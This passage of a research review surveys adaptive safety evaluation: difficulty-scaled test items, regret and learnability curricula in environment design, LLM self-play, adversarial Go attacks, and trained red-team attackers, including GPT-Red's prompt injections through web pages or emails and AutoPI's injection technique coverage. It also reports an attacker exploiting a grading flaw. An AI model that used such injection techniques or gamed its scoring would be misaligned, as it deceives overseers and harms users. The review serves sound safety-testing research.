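| Falcon-H1R-7B, instruction following | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.99 | 1.76 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, sycophancy | −2.44 to 2.18 | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.35 | 2.96 |

The new items clearly helped with Falcon-H1R-7B on harmful requests, where the short test's estimate had been more than a unit too high. They did not help with phi-4, whose two final estimates are 0.54 units apart despite reported standard errors of only 0.05 and 0.03. Those standard errors are calculated as if the curve and the item difficulties were exactly right, so they exclude errors in either, which may be the largest source of uncertainty.

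The last row shows a weakness in the trigger. On the full bank, Phi-4-reasoning-plus was well above the panel's range for sycophancy, but the short test placed it within that range. With only the short test's estimate, nothing would have triggered a search for harder items.

Adding items also gets harder the further a model is from the panel, because an item's difficulty can be measured only if the panel sometimes passes it. If a model were six units above the strongest panel model, the nine panel models together would be expected to pass an item at that model's boundary less than once in 360 responses. The developers would then need to add stronger models to the panel before extending the scale.

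### Which criticisms survive

Wang and colleagues designed the method to place models on a common scale, which they distinguish from searching for the prompts on which models fail most often. There is a good case for such a scale, because fixed benchmarks saturate. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that average attack success rates can't fairly compare two models if the attacker adjusts the difficulty to each one.

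Given that purpose, dropping items that every model passes 97% of the time or always fails is reasonable, since they barely affect a model's position. But people might read too much into the score. A high position on the harmful-request scale is weak evidence that a model rarely fails on ordinary requests, and it doesn't rule out a prompt that works every time. Wang and colleagues list limitations including the small panel, biased judges and the limited range of requests, but not rare failures on easy items or reliable attacks. Publishing the discarded items with their raw pass counts would largely fix this for the items already tested, and would take almost no extra work.

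The method has other problems even as a measure of position. The curve mispredicts pass rates by more than chance can explain, the reported standard errors are too small, and estimates outside the panel's range can be off by a unit or more. These problems matter little for telling a weak model from a strong one, but they matter a lot for deciding whether a new version is 0.2 units safer than the last.

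The method only partly handles failures that its scale doesn't cover. Its separate scales show that Falcon-H1R-7B ranks far above the panel at refusing harmful requests and far below it at answering harmless ones, a trade-off that a single safety score could hide. But the search can only combine requests and modifications from its lists, and its multi-turn conversations follow scripts fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues say that new kinds of attack would require additions to the lists. They noticed one unusual failure only through a separate audit of cut-off responses. Qwen3-30B-A3B hit the length limit in 23% of its responses to harmful requests, and they traced its unusually large effect on the results to loops of garbled characters.

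### Other ways to generate items of a chosen difficulty

Truong and colleagues avoid most of the work of running a panel by predicting an item's difficulty from its text. They train a generator to write questions at a requested difficulty, rewarding it less the further the predicted difficulty is from the request. When they keep the best match of 64 candidates, the average error is 0.12 units on training data and 0.15 on test data. These errors compare requested difficulty with predicted difficulty, so they don't show how hard the questions are for real models.

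As a further check, Truong and colleagues generated two sets of 1,000 questions in the style of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, and gave them to 35 models. For the eight models held out of calibration, ability on the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with ability on the originals. The method can therefore produce an approximate ranking with little effort. But a text-based predictor gives each question one difficulty for all models, so it could not have predicted the particular weakness that direct search found in the DeepSeek model. Truong and colleagues also warn that a poor predictor can produce questions of the wrong difficulty or content, and recommend human review.

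*Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) generates questions about bias, ethics and toxicity, with the difficulty set to match the target's estimated ability. The answers from the models being tested are used to measure each question's actual difficulty. If this is close to the requested difficulty, the answers count towards the score. If it is far off, the question is set aside for retraining the generator. This keeps the test near the target's estimated ability, but a question meant to be borderline has no effect on the score if it turns out to be much easier or harder.

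Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, generate items by difficulty to fill gaps anywhere on the scale, not only at the frontier. They prove that a benchmark can miss a change in a model, however many times the tester repeats the items, if the change is confined to a range of difficulty no wider than the benchmark's largest gap. A bank with items only near the frontier leaves large gaps on both sides, and collecting 4,000 responses per item instead of 40 would not fill them.

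When a tester doesn't know where two models differ, Sun and colleagues recommend spreading items evenly over the whole difficulty scale. Their program rewrites existing items until one lands near the middle of a gap between items. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. These benchmarks all test capabilities such as mathematics, and the method has not yet had a comparable trial on safety tests. The method also spreads items by difficulty alone, so a benchmark could cover the scale evenly and still omit a kind of failure.

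## Experiments with generated training environments and self-play

The methods in the last section generate tests to measure a model. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train agents by trial and error, use similar generators to choose what an agent practises. They then usually test the agent on tasks the generator didn't produce, so their experiments show how agents perform outside the region the generator concentrates on.

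### Regret and the PAIRED algorithm

In this field, a *level* is one configuration of an environment, such as a maze with its walls in particular places. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *unsupervised environment design* for the problem of choosing levels automatically. The two obvious solutions work badly. Placing walls at random rarely produces anything like a real maze. A generator rewarded for making the agent fail soon learns to wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from an unsolvable maze.

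Dennis and colleagues instead reward the generator for *regret*:

regret = best achievable return on the level − the agent's return

The return is the total reward from an attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less. Regret is zero if the goal is walled off, because even a perfect agent would fail, and also if the agent has mastered the level, because it cannot do better.

Nobody knows the best achievable return on a freshly generated level, so their algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. Each round goes as follows:

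1. The generator places the starting point, then the goal, then the walls one at a time.
2. The agent in training (the "protagonist") and a second learning agent (the "antagonist") each attempt the level several times.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this difference as a reward, and the protagonist receives it as a penalty.

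If the antagonist's best return is 0.8 and the protagonist averages 0.3, the generator's reward is 0.5. Quick solutions earn a higher return, so the generator gets the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to make harder levels.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. On a labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a failure-seeking generator and 0% for agents trained on random levels. On a harder maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from only 50 trials. Later methods have mostly outperformed PAIRED, but many of them are still designed to maximise regret.

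### When regret can't be reduced

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a flaw in this aim that they call *regret stagnation*. In their example, an agent in a T-shaped maze has to turn left or right at the end of a corridor without seeing where the goal is. The reward is 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. The agent can only guess, so its average reward is 0, while an agent that knew the goal's location would get 1. The regret is therefore 1, and training cannot lower it.

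Suppose the generator can also propose ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Their regret is at most 0.9, so a generator that maximises regret will always propose the T-mazes instead. The agent then trains only on T-mazes, where it can't do better than guess, and may never learn to solve an ordinary maze.

Beukman and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the generator has exact regret values. In one experiment, the agent has to pull the correct one of 64 levers. On some levels it can see which lever is correct, and on others it has to guess, with stakes ten times as high. Regret is about 19.7 on the guessing levels and at most 2 on the others. The regret-maximising method trained its agent almost entirely on the guessing levels, and the agent failed on the levels where it could see the answer.

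Their remedy, ReMiDi, works in rounds. The first round trains on the highest-regret levels as usual. The program then freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation those levels can produce, removes those levels from the generator's options, and starts again with levels the agent can tell apart from them. In theory, each round keeps the previous round's worst-case guarantee and can only improve the worst case among the remaining levels. In practice, a few rounds are enough.

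ReMiDi's agent guessed as well as possible on the hidden-answer levels and was always right on the visible ones. Simulated robots showed the same pattern when the generator could choose between walking tasks and guessing tasks. Average return on undisturbed walking rose from −50 to 257 for a four-legged "ant" and from 126 to 344 for a two-legged walker.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce the problem, and they say it has not been a major obstacle in many earlier benchmarks, partly because practical methods use inaccurate estimates of regret. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations a level can produce, which is hard to work out in a complicated environment.

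### What the practical estimates measured

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined how inaccurate those estimates are. Two estimates are common. *Positive value loss* measures how much better an attempt went than the agent expected. *Maximum Monte Carlo* subtracts the return the agent currently expects from the best return it has ever had on the level. Methods such as Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) use these estimates to score random levels and store the highest-scoring ones for further practice. A related method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels.

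Rutherford and colleagues took 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and compared each level's scores with its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability, but it was so noisy that many solved levels also scored highly. The stored levels reflected this:

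| Levels | Average success rate | Average learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| All randomly sampled levels | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Levels chosen for learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

Methods meant to find an agent's weaknesses were thus mostly collecting levels it had already mastered. A generator's stated goal is poor evidence of what it generates, and a tester can easily check the output by measuring pass rates on the saved items.

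Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability, uses the agent's success rate, p, directly and scores each level by p(1 − p). The rationale is that p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so their product approximates the expected gain. In the navigation task, the method runs the agent on 5,000 random levels, trains it for 50 updates on the 100 with the highest learnability, and then samples again. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) later adopted the same score.

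They also tried moving the score's peak away from one half. A peak at 0.6 worked best, performance fell slightly as the peak moved higher, and a peak at 0.99 did poorly. Giving the same score to every level the agent solved only some of the time was worse than p(1 − p) but still beat the older methods. Much of the benefit therefore came from leaving out levels with a success rate of 0 or 1, and the exact position of the peak mattered less.

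### Testing agents on their own worst levels

Researchers had usually compared these methods on a few hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues instead drew 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each agent ten times on every level, and picked the levels where that agent did worst. They then reran the agent on those levels and reported only the new results.

On the hand-designed mazes in Minigrid, a standard test environment, most methods did about equally well, but learnability sampling was clearly ahead on the worst levels. In single-robot navigation, the methods had similar averages over all 10,000 levels and differed mainly on the worst ones. The averages hid this difference because every agent solved most of the levels.

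The second run corrects for capitalisation on chance. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, illustrate this with 2,000 simulated levels, each of which an agent has a 50% chance of solving. After four attempts at each level, the quarter with the lowest scores appears to have a success rate of 19%. When they choose the levels using one set of attempts and score them using another, the estimate is 49%.

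Rutherford and colleagues also checked whether training at the frontier had harmed performance on easy levels, by testing on levels with at most half the usual number of obstacles. Learnability sampling still performed best in the navigation task, and all the methods performed very similarly in Minigrid. This is mild evidence that training at the frontier doesn't harm performance on easy levels. Ten attempts per level would usually miss rare lapses, so the test can't rule them out.

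Rutherford and colleagues built a version of their method that chose only from solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, so it preferred the levels the agent failed most often. It was the only method to match learnability sampling in single-robot navigation. When unsolvable levels were also available, the same score performed poorly because it selected them. The hardest levels were therefore good training material in that setting, as long as something else had already removed the unsolvable ones.

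### Later tests of learnability

Earlier guarantees applied only if training reached an equilibrium, a limitation that Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) address in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their method gives each stored level a probability and gradually shifts probability towards higher-scoring levels, with a bonus for keeping it spread out. They prove that, with suitable step sizes, the method finds a policy that small changes can't noticeably improve against the generator's best response. The proof requires the agent's gain to be the generator's loss, so it covers regret but not learnability. For example, when an agent's success rate on a level rises from 10% to 50%, the level's learnability rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so both the agent and the generator gain.

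The score with weaker theoretical support still performed better in some environments. In Minigrid, where Monette and colleagues could calculate regret exactly, regret produced by far the most robust agents. In XLand-Minigrid, which has millions of different rule sets, their method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability. Their implementation also departs from the proof's assumptions, for example by replacing stored levels during training.

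In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) added a key and a locked door to Minigrid's mazes. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, and only a very small share require it to fetch the key first. Agents trained by learnability sampling performed poorly on test mazes that needed the key. Mead and colleagues suggest that the learnability score misses something because it measures only whether an attempt succeeded, not what happened along the way.

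Rare levels may also never be sampled. If one random maze in 10,000 needed the key, a sample of 5,000 would have only about a 39% chance of containing at least one such maze. A score can't select a level that the sampler never draws, and automated red teaming can miss a rare kind of safety failure for the same reason.

Mead and colleagues' solution combines a generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it with a new regret estimate, based on how much worse an attempt went than the agent's own value estimates suggested was possible. This did best on the key mazes, and its lead grew as they made the training mazes larger, though training took about four times as long. The new estimate also misses hard levels, because it scores any level the agent has never solved as zero. It does this because the program has no way to distinguish a very hard level from an impossible one.

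The broadest comparison so far gives no method a general win. Gilewicz and colleagues trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 ways of choosing terrain, for 350 training runs in total. They then tested each robot on random terrain and on structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that none of the methods had trained on. The results for one robot, Barkour, show how much the choice of test matters:

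| How the method chose training terrain | Success on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty | Success on held-out structured terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Full-difficulty random terrain | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Easy terrain only | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Harder terrain after at least half of attempts succeed | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Learnability, from full-difficulty random terrain | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| Learnability, from easy terrain made gradually harder | 59.9% | 37.2% |

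Training only on easy terrain nearly matched the best result on random terrain but was far behind on held-out terrain. Learnability sampling from full-difficulty terrain did the opposite. The last two rows use the same score, so the source of new levels mattered a lot. Across all five robots, the simple rule in the third row was among the best methods in 13 of 20 comparisons, more often than any other method. On three robots, the method that led on random terrain did not lead on held-out terrain. Gilewicz and colleagues' learnability method only approximates the original, which periodically rebuilds its whole collection of levels.

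Unlike Rutherford and colleagues, they found that testing on the worst quarter of levels changed little. On four of the five robots, the methods that did best on those levels were also among the best on average. Worst-case testing may therefore be most useful when agents already solve nearly everything, as leading language models do on many safety benchmarks.

### Language models that write problems for each other

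Self-play systems for language models apply the same idea to text. In *SPICE*, one model is both challenger and solver. As challenger it reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and as solver it has to answer without seeing the document. The program samples eight answers and calculates the challenger's reward from v, the variance of the right-or-wrong results:

reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

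The next table compares this with three other scores. Learnability is multiplied by four so that its maximum is 1, and the boundary reward uses the formula from Dynamic Boundary Evaluation.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Regret if a perfect solver always succeeds (1 − p) | Learnability × 4 | Boundary reward | *SPICE* reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
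| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The last three columns peak in the same place, but *SPICE*'s reward is flatter near the peak, so a challenger loses little reward by writing questions the solver gets right a quarter of the time. Only regret is highest for questions the solver always gets wrong.

The variance reward raised a four-billion-parameter model's average score on tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8% to 44.9%. Two other challenger rewards gave averages of 40.7% and 43.6%, so the choice of reward accounted for up to 4.2 of the 9.1 points gained.

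Both roles improved during training. When later challengers wrote questions for a fixed early solver, its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. When later solvers answered questions from a fixed early challenger, their pass rate rose from 55% to 85%. Testing each side against a fixed opponent matters because a pass rate that stays at 50% while both sides train could mean that both are improving or that neither is.

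*SPICE* gets its variety from a collection of 20,000 documents. According to the paper, self-play without an outside source tends to stall because the model trains on its own factual errors and because a challenger with no more information than the solver drifts towards simpler, more repetitive questions.

Other systems reward variety explicitly. *OpenSIR* (2025), in which one model alternates between teacher and student, rewards the teacher for problems that differ from earlier ones. Without that part of the reward, the number of distinct mathematical concepts in its problems fell 44%, from 5,914 to 3,328. The difficulty reward was still in place, so targeting difficulty alone did not preserve the range of concepts.

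Counting problems that look different can also overstate variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes self-play systems whose problems vary within each batch but repeat those of earlier rounds, or vary in wording but need the same reasoning. The attackers in the first section that kept rewording a single request had a similar problem. The range of skills or attack techniques across the whole run is therefore a better measure of a generator's coverage than differences in wording within a batch.

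The Self-play SWE-RL analysis argues that a challenger can keep the solve rate near the value that earns the most reward while teaching the solver nothing useful. For example, the challenger could ask for the result of a hidden coin flip. The solver would be right half the time and could never improve, so the challenger could earn the maximum reward indefinitely.

The T-mazes that cause regret stagnation also cause stagnation under learnability. An agent that guesses gets half of them right, so they have the highest possible learnability, 0.25. Switching from regret to learnability does help with the 64 levers, where guessing succeeds so rarely that learnability is only about 0.015. But a pass rate alone isn't enough to tell a half-learned skill from an outcome that depends on chance.

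### How superhuman Go programs lost to weak players

Self-play in board games keeps the difficulty near the limit of a program's ability, because an opponent of equal strength wins about half the games. KataGo, an open-source Go program, became far stronger than any human by training this way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and co-authors, 2023) describes an attacker trained to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

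The attacking program's main strategy is to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human amateurs can easily beat the attacking program. Its attack also worked on other strong Go programs not used in its training, and a skilled human player could learn the attack and win without a computer's help.

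If we rated every player on a single scale of strength, we would expect such an attacker to lose almost every game against KataGo. The attack is therefore an off-scale failure, and because it works nearly every time, it is also a hard-side failure. Ordinary opponents of any strength would probably not have exposed it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and co-authors tested three defences. Each time, they trained a new attacker against the defended program:

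| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence training | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network, trained from scratch | 78% |

Some of the defended programs resisted the attacks they had trained on, but new attackers still found ways to win, mostly through other versions of the same ring-shaped trap. If the researchers had rerun only the old attack, they would have concluded that those defences worked.

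These results show that a program can play excellently against well-matched opponents and still have a weakness that a poor player can exploit. They don't show that self-play caused the weakness, since nobody has trained an equally strong program in a completely different way and attacked it. The attacker also has unusually good conditions in Go, with exact rules, a clear winner and millions of practice games against a fixed opponent.

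### From training agents to testing safety

Researchers who study training prefer a success rate near one half for two main reasons. An agent that always fails a level has no successful attempt to learn from, and the level may be impossible. Both reasons are weaker for safety tests. A tester learns something important from an attack that always works, and a safe response to a harmful request almost always exists, because the model can refuse.

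If a perfectly safe model would pass every item, the regret on an item is 1 − p, so a tester who maximised regret would look for the reliable attacks that selecting for learnability discards. A few of the items found this way would have faulty scoring rules that no response could satisfy, and the tester would have to remove them.

The argument against easy levels in training is that they waste practice time, which has no bearing on whether a deployed model sometimes fails easy requests. There is also some reason to expect that training at the frontier affects performance on easy tasks. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) argues that when tasks have different best solutions, a sequence that speeds up learning necessarily causes some forgetting of earlier tasks. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) adds that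 adaptive selection makes learning less stable, because each choice of levels changes the agent, which then affects the next choice. A developer who trains a model on newly found attacks therefore has good reason to repeat the easy tests afterwards, even if the model passed them all before.

The problem of levels that depend on chance does carry over to testing, where the chance can come from the judge. Suppose a model gives the same borderline response every time and the judge calls it unsafe half the time. The item then has a measured pass rate of 50% and earns the highest possible reward. Judging one stored response several times would expose this with little effort, and items with inconsistent verdicts could then earn no reward.

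Separate worst-case testing also carries over to language models, but "the worst 1%" is harder to define. Rutherford and colleagues could draw 10,000 levels from the full set of mazes their program could build, but no one can sample from all the requests that people might send to a language model. The worst 1% of recorded conversations would differ greatly from the worst 1% of written attacks, so a tester who reports such a figure needs to say where the items came from.

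## Experiments with attackers trained against language models

Researchers train attackers against language models much as they train agents to solve mazes, by making successful behaviour more likely. Most of these attackers earn their reward for breaking the target, not for finding prompts that work half the time. But attackers trained with one popular method still learn most when about half their prompts work, so these experiments help separate the effects of difficulty from those of rewarding success.

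### What a group of attempts teaches an attacker

In group-based reinforcement learning, the attacker writes several different prompts, say 16, for the same harmful behaviour. Each prompt earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The program then compares each prompt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and prompts with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 prompts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing.

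If each prompt has the same chance s of working, the share of groups that contain both successes and failures is:

1 − s^16 − (1 − s)^16

| Chance that a prompt works | Groups of 16 that teach the attacker something |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | more than 99.99% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |

An attacker trained against a very robust target therefore gets almost no training signal. At a success rate of 0.1%, it has to write about 1,000 prompts for each group it can learn from.

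Mixed groups also differ in how much training signal they provide. With k successes out of 16, the positive advantages add up to √(k(16 − k)), which is 3.9 for one success and 8 for eight. This total is proportional to the square root of learnability, so it also peaks when half the prompts succeed.

The success rate determines how much an attacker learns, but whatever the rate, training on a group with both successes and failures favours the prompts that worked. An attacker whose prompts work half the time will therefore move towards prompts that always work. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation's search would stay at that rate, because its reward is highest at a pass rate of one half.

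Half the prompts in a group can work without any single prompt working half the time. For example, eight of the 16 prompts can break the target on every attempt while the other eight never do. That group gives the strongest possible signal, and it teaches the attacker to write reliable attacks. In group-based training, the attacker therefore learns most from behaviours of middling difficulty, but reliable attacks aren't discarded as they are by a frontier-seeking generator.

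### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender against each other in three separate runs. Each run had 24 attacker updates, with a defender update after every second one, and the attacker's reward depended only on success. During training, the typical success rate of the attacks rose from 4% to 40%, and the share of groups with both successes and failures rose from 39% to 89%. If all behaviours had been equally easy to elicit, the formula would have given shares of about 50% at the start and nearly 100% at the end. The shortfall suggests that some behaviours remained much easier or harder to elicit than others.

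Tava measured diversity by converting each attack into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the distance between attacks aimed at the same behaviour. Dividing the average after training by the average before training gives the share of diversity that an attacker retained, which was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 for the three attackers. During training, the share of test behaviours that they elicited from the original defender with their first attack rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

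Part of the measured fall in diversity comes from length, because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings and the attacks grew longer. Comparing attacks of similar length gives 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The strategies also became less varied, with hypothetical and fictional framings rising from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. One run lost as much diversity but still spread its successes across four strategies, so its attacks probably also became more alike within each strategy.

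*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared three versions of this training to look for the cause. The table shows success rates against the original defender.

| Version | Diversity retained at iteration 12 | Diversity retained at iteration 24 | Successful attacks at iteration 12 | Successful attacks at iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender keeps improving | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
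| Defender stays frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Defender keeps improving, attacker learns at half the rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The attacker facing a frozen defender lost half its diversity by iteration 12, so the defender's changes can't be the main cause of the narrowing. In this experiment, updating the defender delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but didn't prevent it.

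The size of that delay is uncertain because each version had only one run. The first two versions had identical settings until the first defender update, yet their diversity already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2. Their different attack success rates do not explain the whole diversity gap at iteration 12. When Tava compared checkpoints at which 40% to 50% of attacks worked, the attacker with the improving defender had kept 0.93 of its diversity, while the one with the frozen defender had kept 0.68.

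The reward for success is the more likely cause. In all three versions, attacks that resembled a successful attack from the previous iteration were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work than other attacks. This advantage was about as large just after a defender update as between updates. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, including the first, successful attacks were also more alike than the full set of attacks. Training on the successes would make the next set of attacks more alike, and the successes in that set even more so.

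In the last four iterations, at least 80% of the training attacks in the first two versions began with the same four words. These attacks worked about 60% of the time, while those that began differently worked about half the time. The attackers had thus almost stopped writing prompts that were only slightly less successful, including many that a frontier-seeking generator would have kept.

Tava presents this explanation as unproven but the best fit for the records. No version changed the reward, which would test the explanation directly. In the earlier runs, a strategy's over-representation among successes barely predicted whether the attacker would use it more in the next iteration, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.15. A single classifier judged every attack, so some of the advantage may come from wording it tends to count as a success.

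### When repairs push the attacker towards new failures

In another study, repairing the target produced much more varied attacks. Yun and colleagues compared their method, which periodically repairs the target, with earlier ones that attack a fixed target. They used 1,024 prompts from each method to train four small models to refuse, then attacked those models with prompts from all the methods. Models trained on prompts from the best earlier method had an average defence rate of 91.0%, meaning 9% of the attacks still drew a toxic response. Training on prompts from Yun and colleagues' method raised the rate to 99.7%.

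The attacks in that test included the new method's own prompts, which gave it an advantage. In a more informative cross-test on one of the models, about 31% of the new method's prompts broke a version trained on the earlier method's prompts, but only 0.07% of the earlier method's prompts broke a version trained on the new ones. The earlier attacker, which had a fixed target, therefore missed many failures that the new one found and found almost no additional ones.

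Yun and colleagues also found that embedding distance can overstate variety. Some attackers scored well on it even though nearly all their prompts concerned a few kinds of harm. The researchers therefore compared prompts by harm category too, and their method also did better on that measure. The method's diversity rose for about five rounds of repair and then levelled off.

These results probably differ from Tava's because the repairs were stronger. Each of Tava's defender updates used at most 64 successful attacks and took about 12 training steps. At the end, 57% to 65% of the attacker's training attacks still succeeded against the updated defender, so there was little pressure on the attacker to change. Yun and colleagues instead trained the target on all the successful prompts collected so far. A repair can push an attacker towards new failures only if it stops the old attacks from working.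 Resetting the attacker after each repair may also explain some of the gain, because it removed the attacker's learned preference for one approach.

### Training against many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red uses self-play on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. In a typical task, the attacker may change one piece of outside material that the defender will read, such as a web page or an email. It tests drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one final attack. The attacker earns a reward if that attack works and stays within the rules, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

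In preliminary runs with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. They give no numbers for this, but it agrees with Tava's measurements. They also found that training against several defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's weaknesses. In that setup, an attack that works on one defender gets no reward when the next defender resists it.

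One experiment used an early version of the attacker and nine frozen defenders. Many of the attacks found against one defender failed to transfer to the other eight. Differences between targets can therefore encourage variety in attacks even when none of the targets is improving. However, the experiment doesn't show how varied the attacks on any one defender were, and a developer usually wants to know about one particular model.

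On scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in far more cases than the human competitors had. Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every way, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't consider. The comparison couldn't test the ability to find them, because the competition scenarios fixed the attacker's goal and where the attack would appear.

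An attacker rewarded for success will also learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one of GPT-Red's training tasks, the system message banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often use ambiguous cases like this. Such an attack can look perfectly reliable, so a tester should read the responses before counting it as a serious vulnerability.

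### Success rate and technique coverage

A high success rate can come from repeating a few techniques. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) therefore reports technique coverage, the share of techniques on a fixed list that produced at least one successful attack. The list has 34 techniques for writing a prompt injection, grouped into six classes by how the text influences the model. Examples include disguising where an instruction came from, making it hard to read and applying social pressure.

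Damianakis and Psounis's system, AutoPI, needs no training. It can search either by repeatedly refining a strong starting attack or by writing an attack for every variant of every technique and then revising the ones that fail. They compared both methods with trained attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does tasks such as banking and booking travel. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trains its attacker by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the test. The table shows results against Qwen3.6-35B. A scenario counts as broken if any attempt succeeds.

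| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques with a success, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Climbing the Hill* | 100 | 87.4% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one starting attack | 529 | 67.0% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 100 | 65.4% | 22 |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |

The two AutoPI rows are the best comparison because they use the same target, attack-writing model and number of attempts. Refinement broke more than 1.5 times as many scenarios as the broader search but covered only 20 techniques, compared with 31. It had found all 20 by attempt 100, and its remaining 429 attempts broke more scenarios without adding any techniques. The broader search had covered 24 techniques by attempt 100 and found another 7 after that.

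The difference between the broad search and the trained attackers is smaller than the table suggests, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a rare technique, and the attackers also combined techniques to different degrees. With 98 successes each, the broad search covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and *Climbing the Hill* 16.5. Using the same list to write and score the attacks may also favour AutoPI. Damianakis and Psounis checked this with embeddings, which don't depend on the list. Across all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as the broad search's by one embedding model and more varied by another. On scenarios that the starting attack couldn't break, the broad search's attacks were more varied by both models.

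Too few attacks succeeded against the more robust Claude Haiku 5.5 to rank the methods. The broad search broke 6 of 97 scenarios, the two trained attackers broke 5 each, and the unchanged starting attack broke 4.

Damianakis and Psounis also cite *ASPIRE* (2026), another system for testing agents, in support of the same conclusion. *ASPIRE* counts each unique combination of consequence, method and environment as one vulnerability. They report that its search had a higher success rate when it only refined earlier attacks than when it only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but found 24 unique vulnerabilities instead of 81. *ASPIRE* itself argues that red teaming should look for a wide range of consequences as well as a large number of successful attacks.

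The other result comes from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, as described by Damianakis and Psounis. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one technique. The general attacker had evidently not exhausted that technique. A tester could find such gaps by giving each technique its own share of the attempts, much as an adaptive exam uses quotas to cover each content area.

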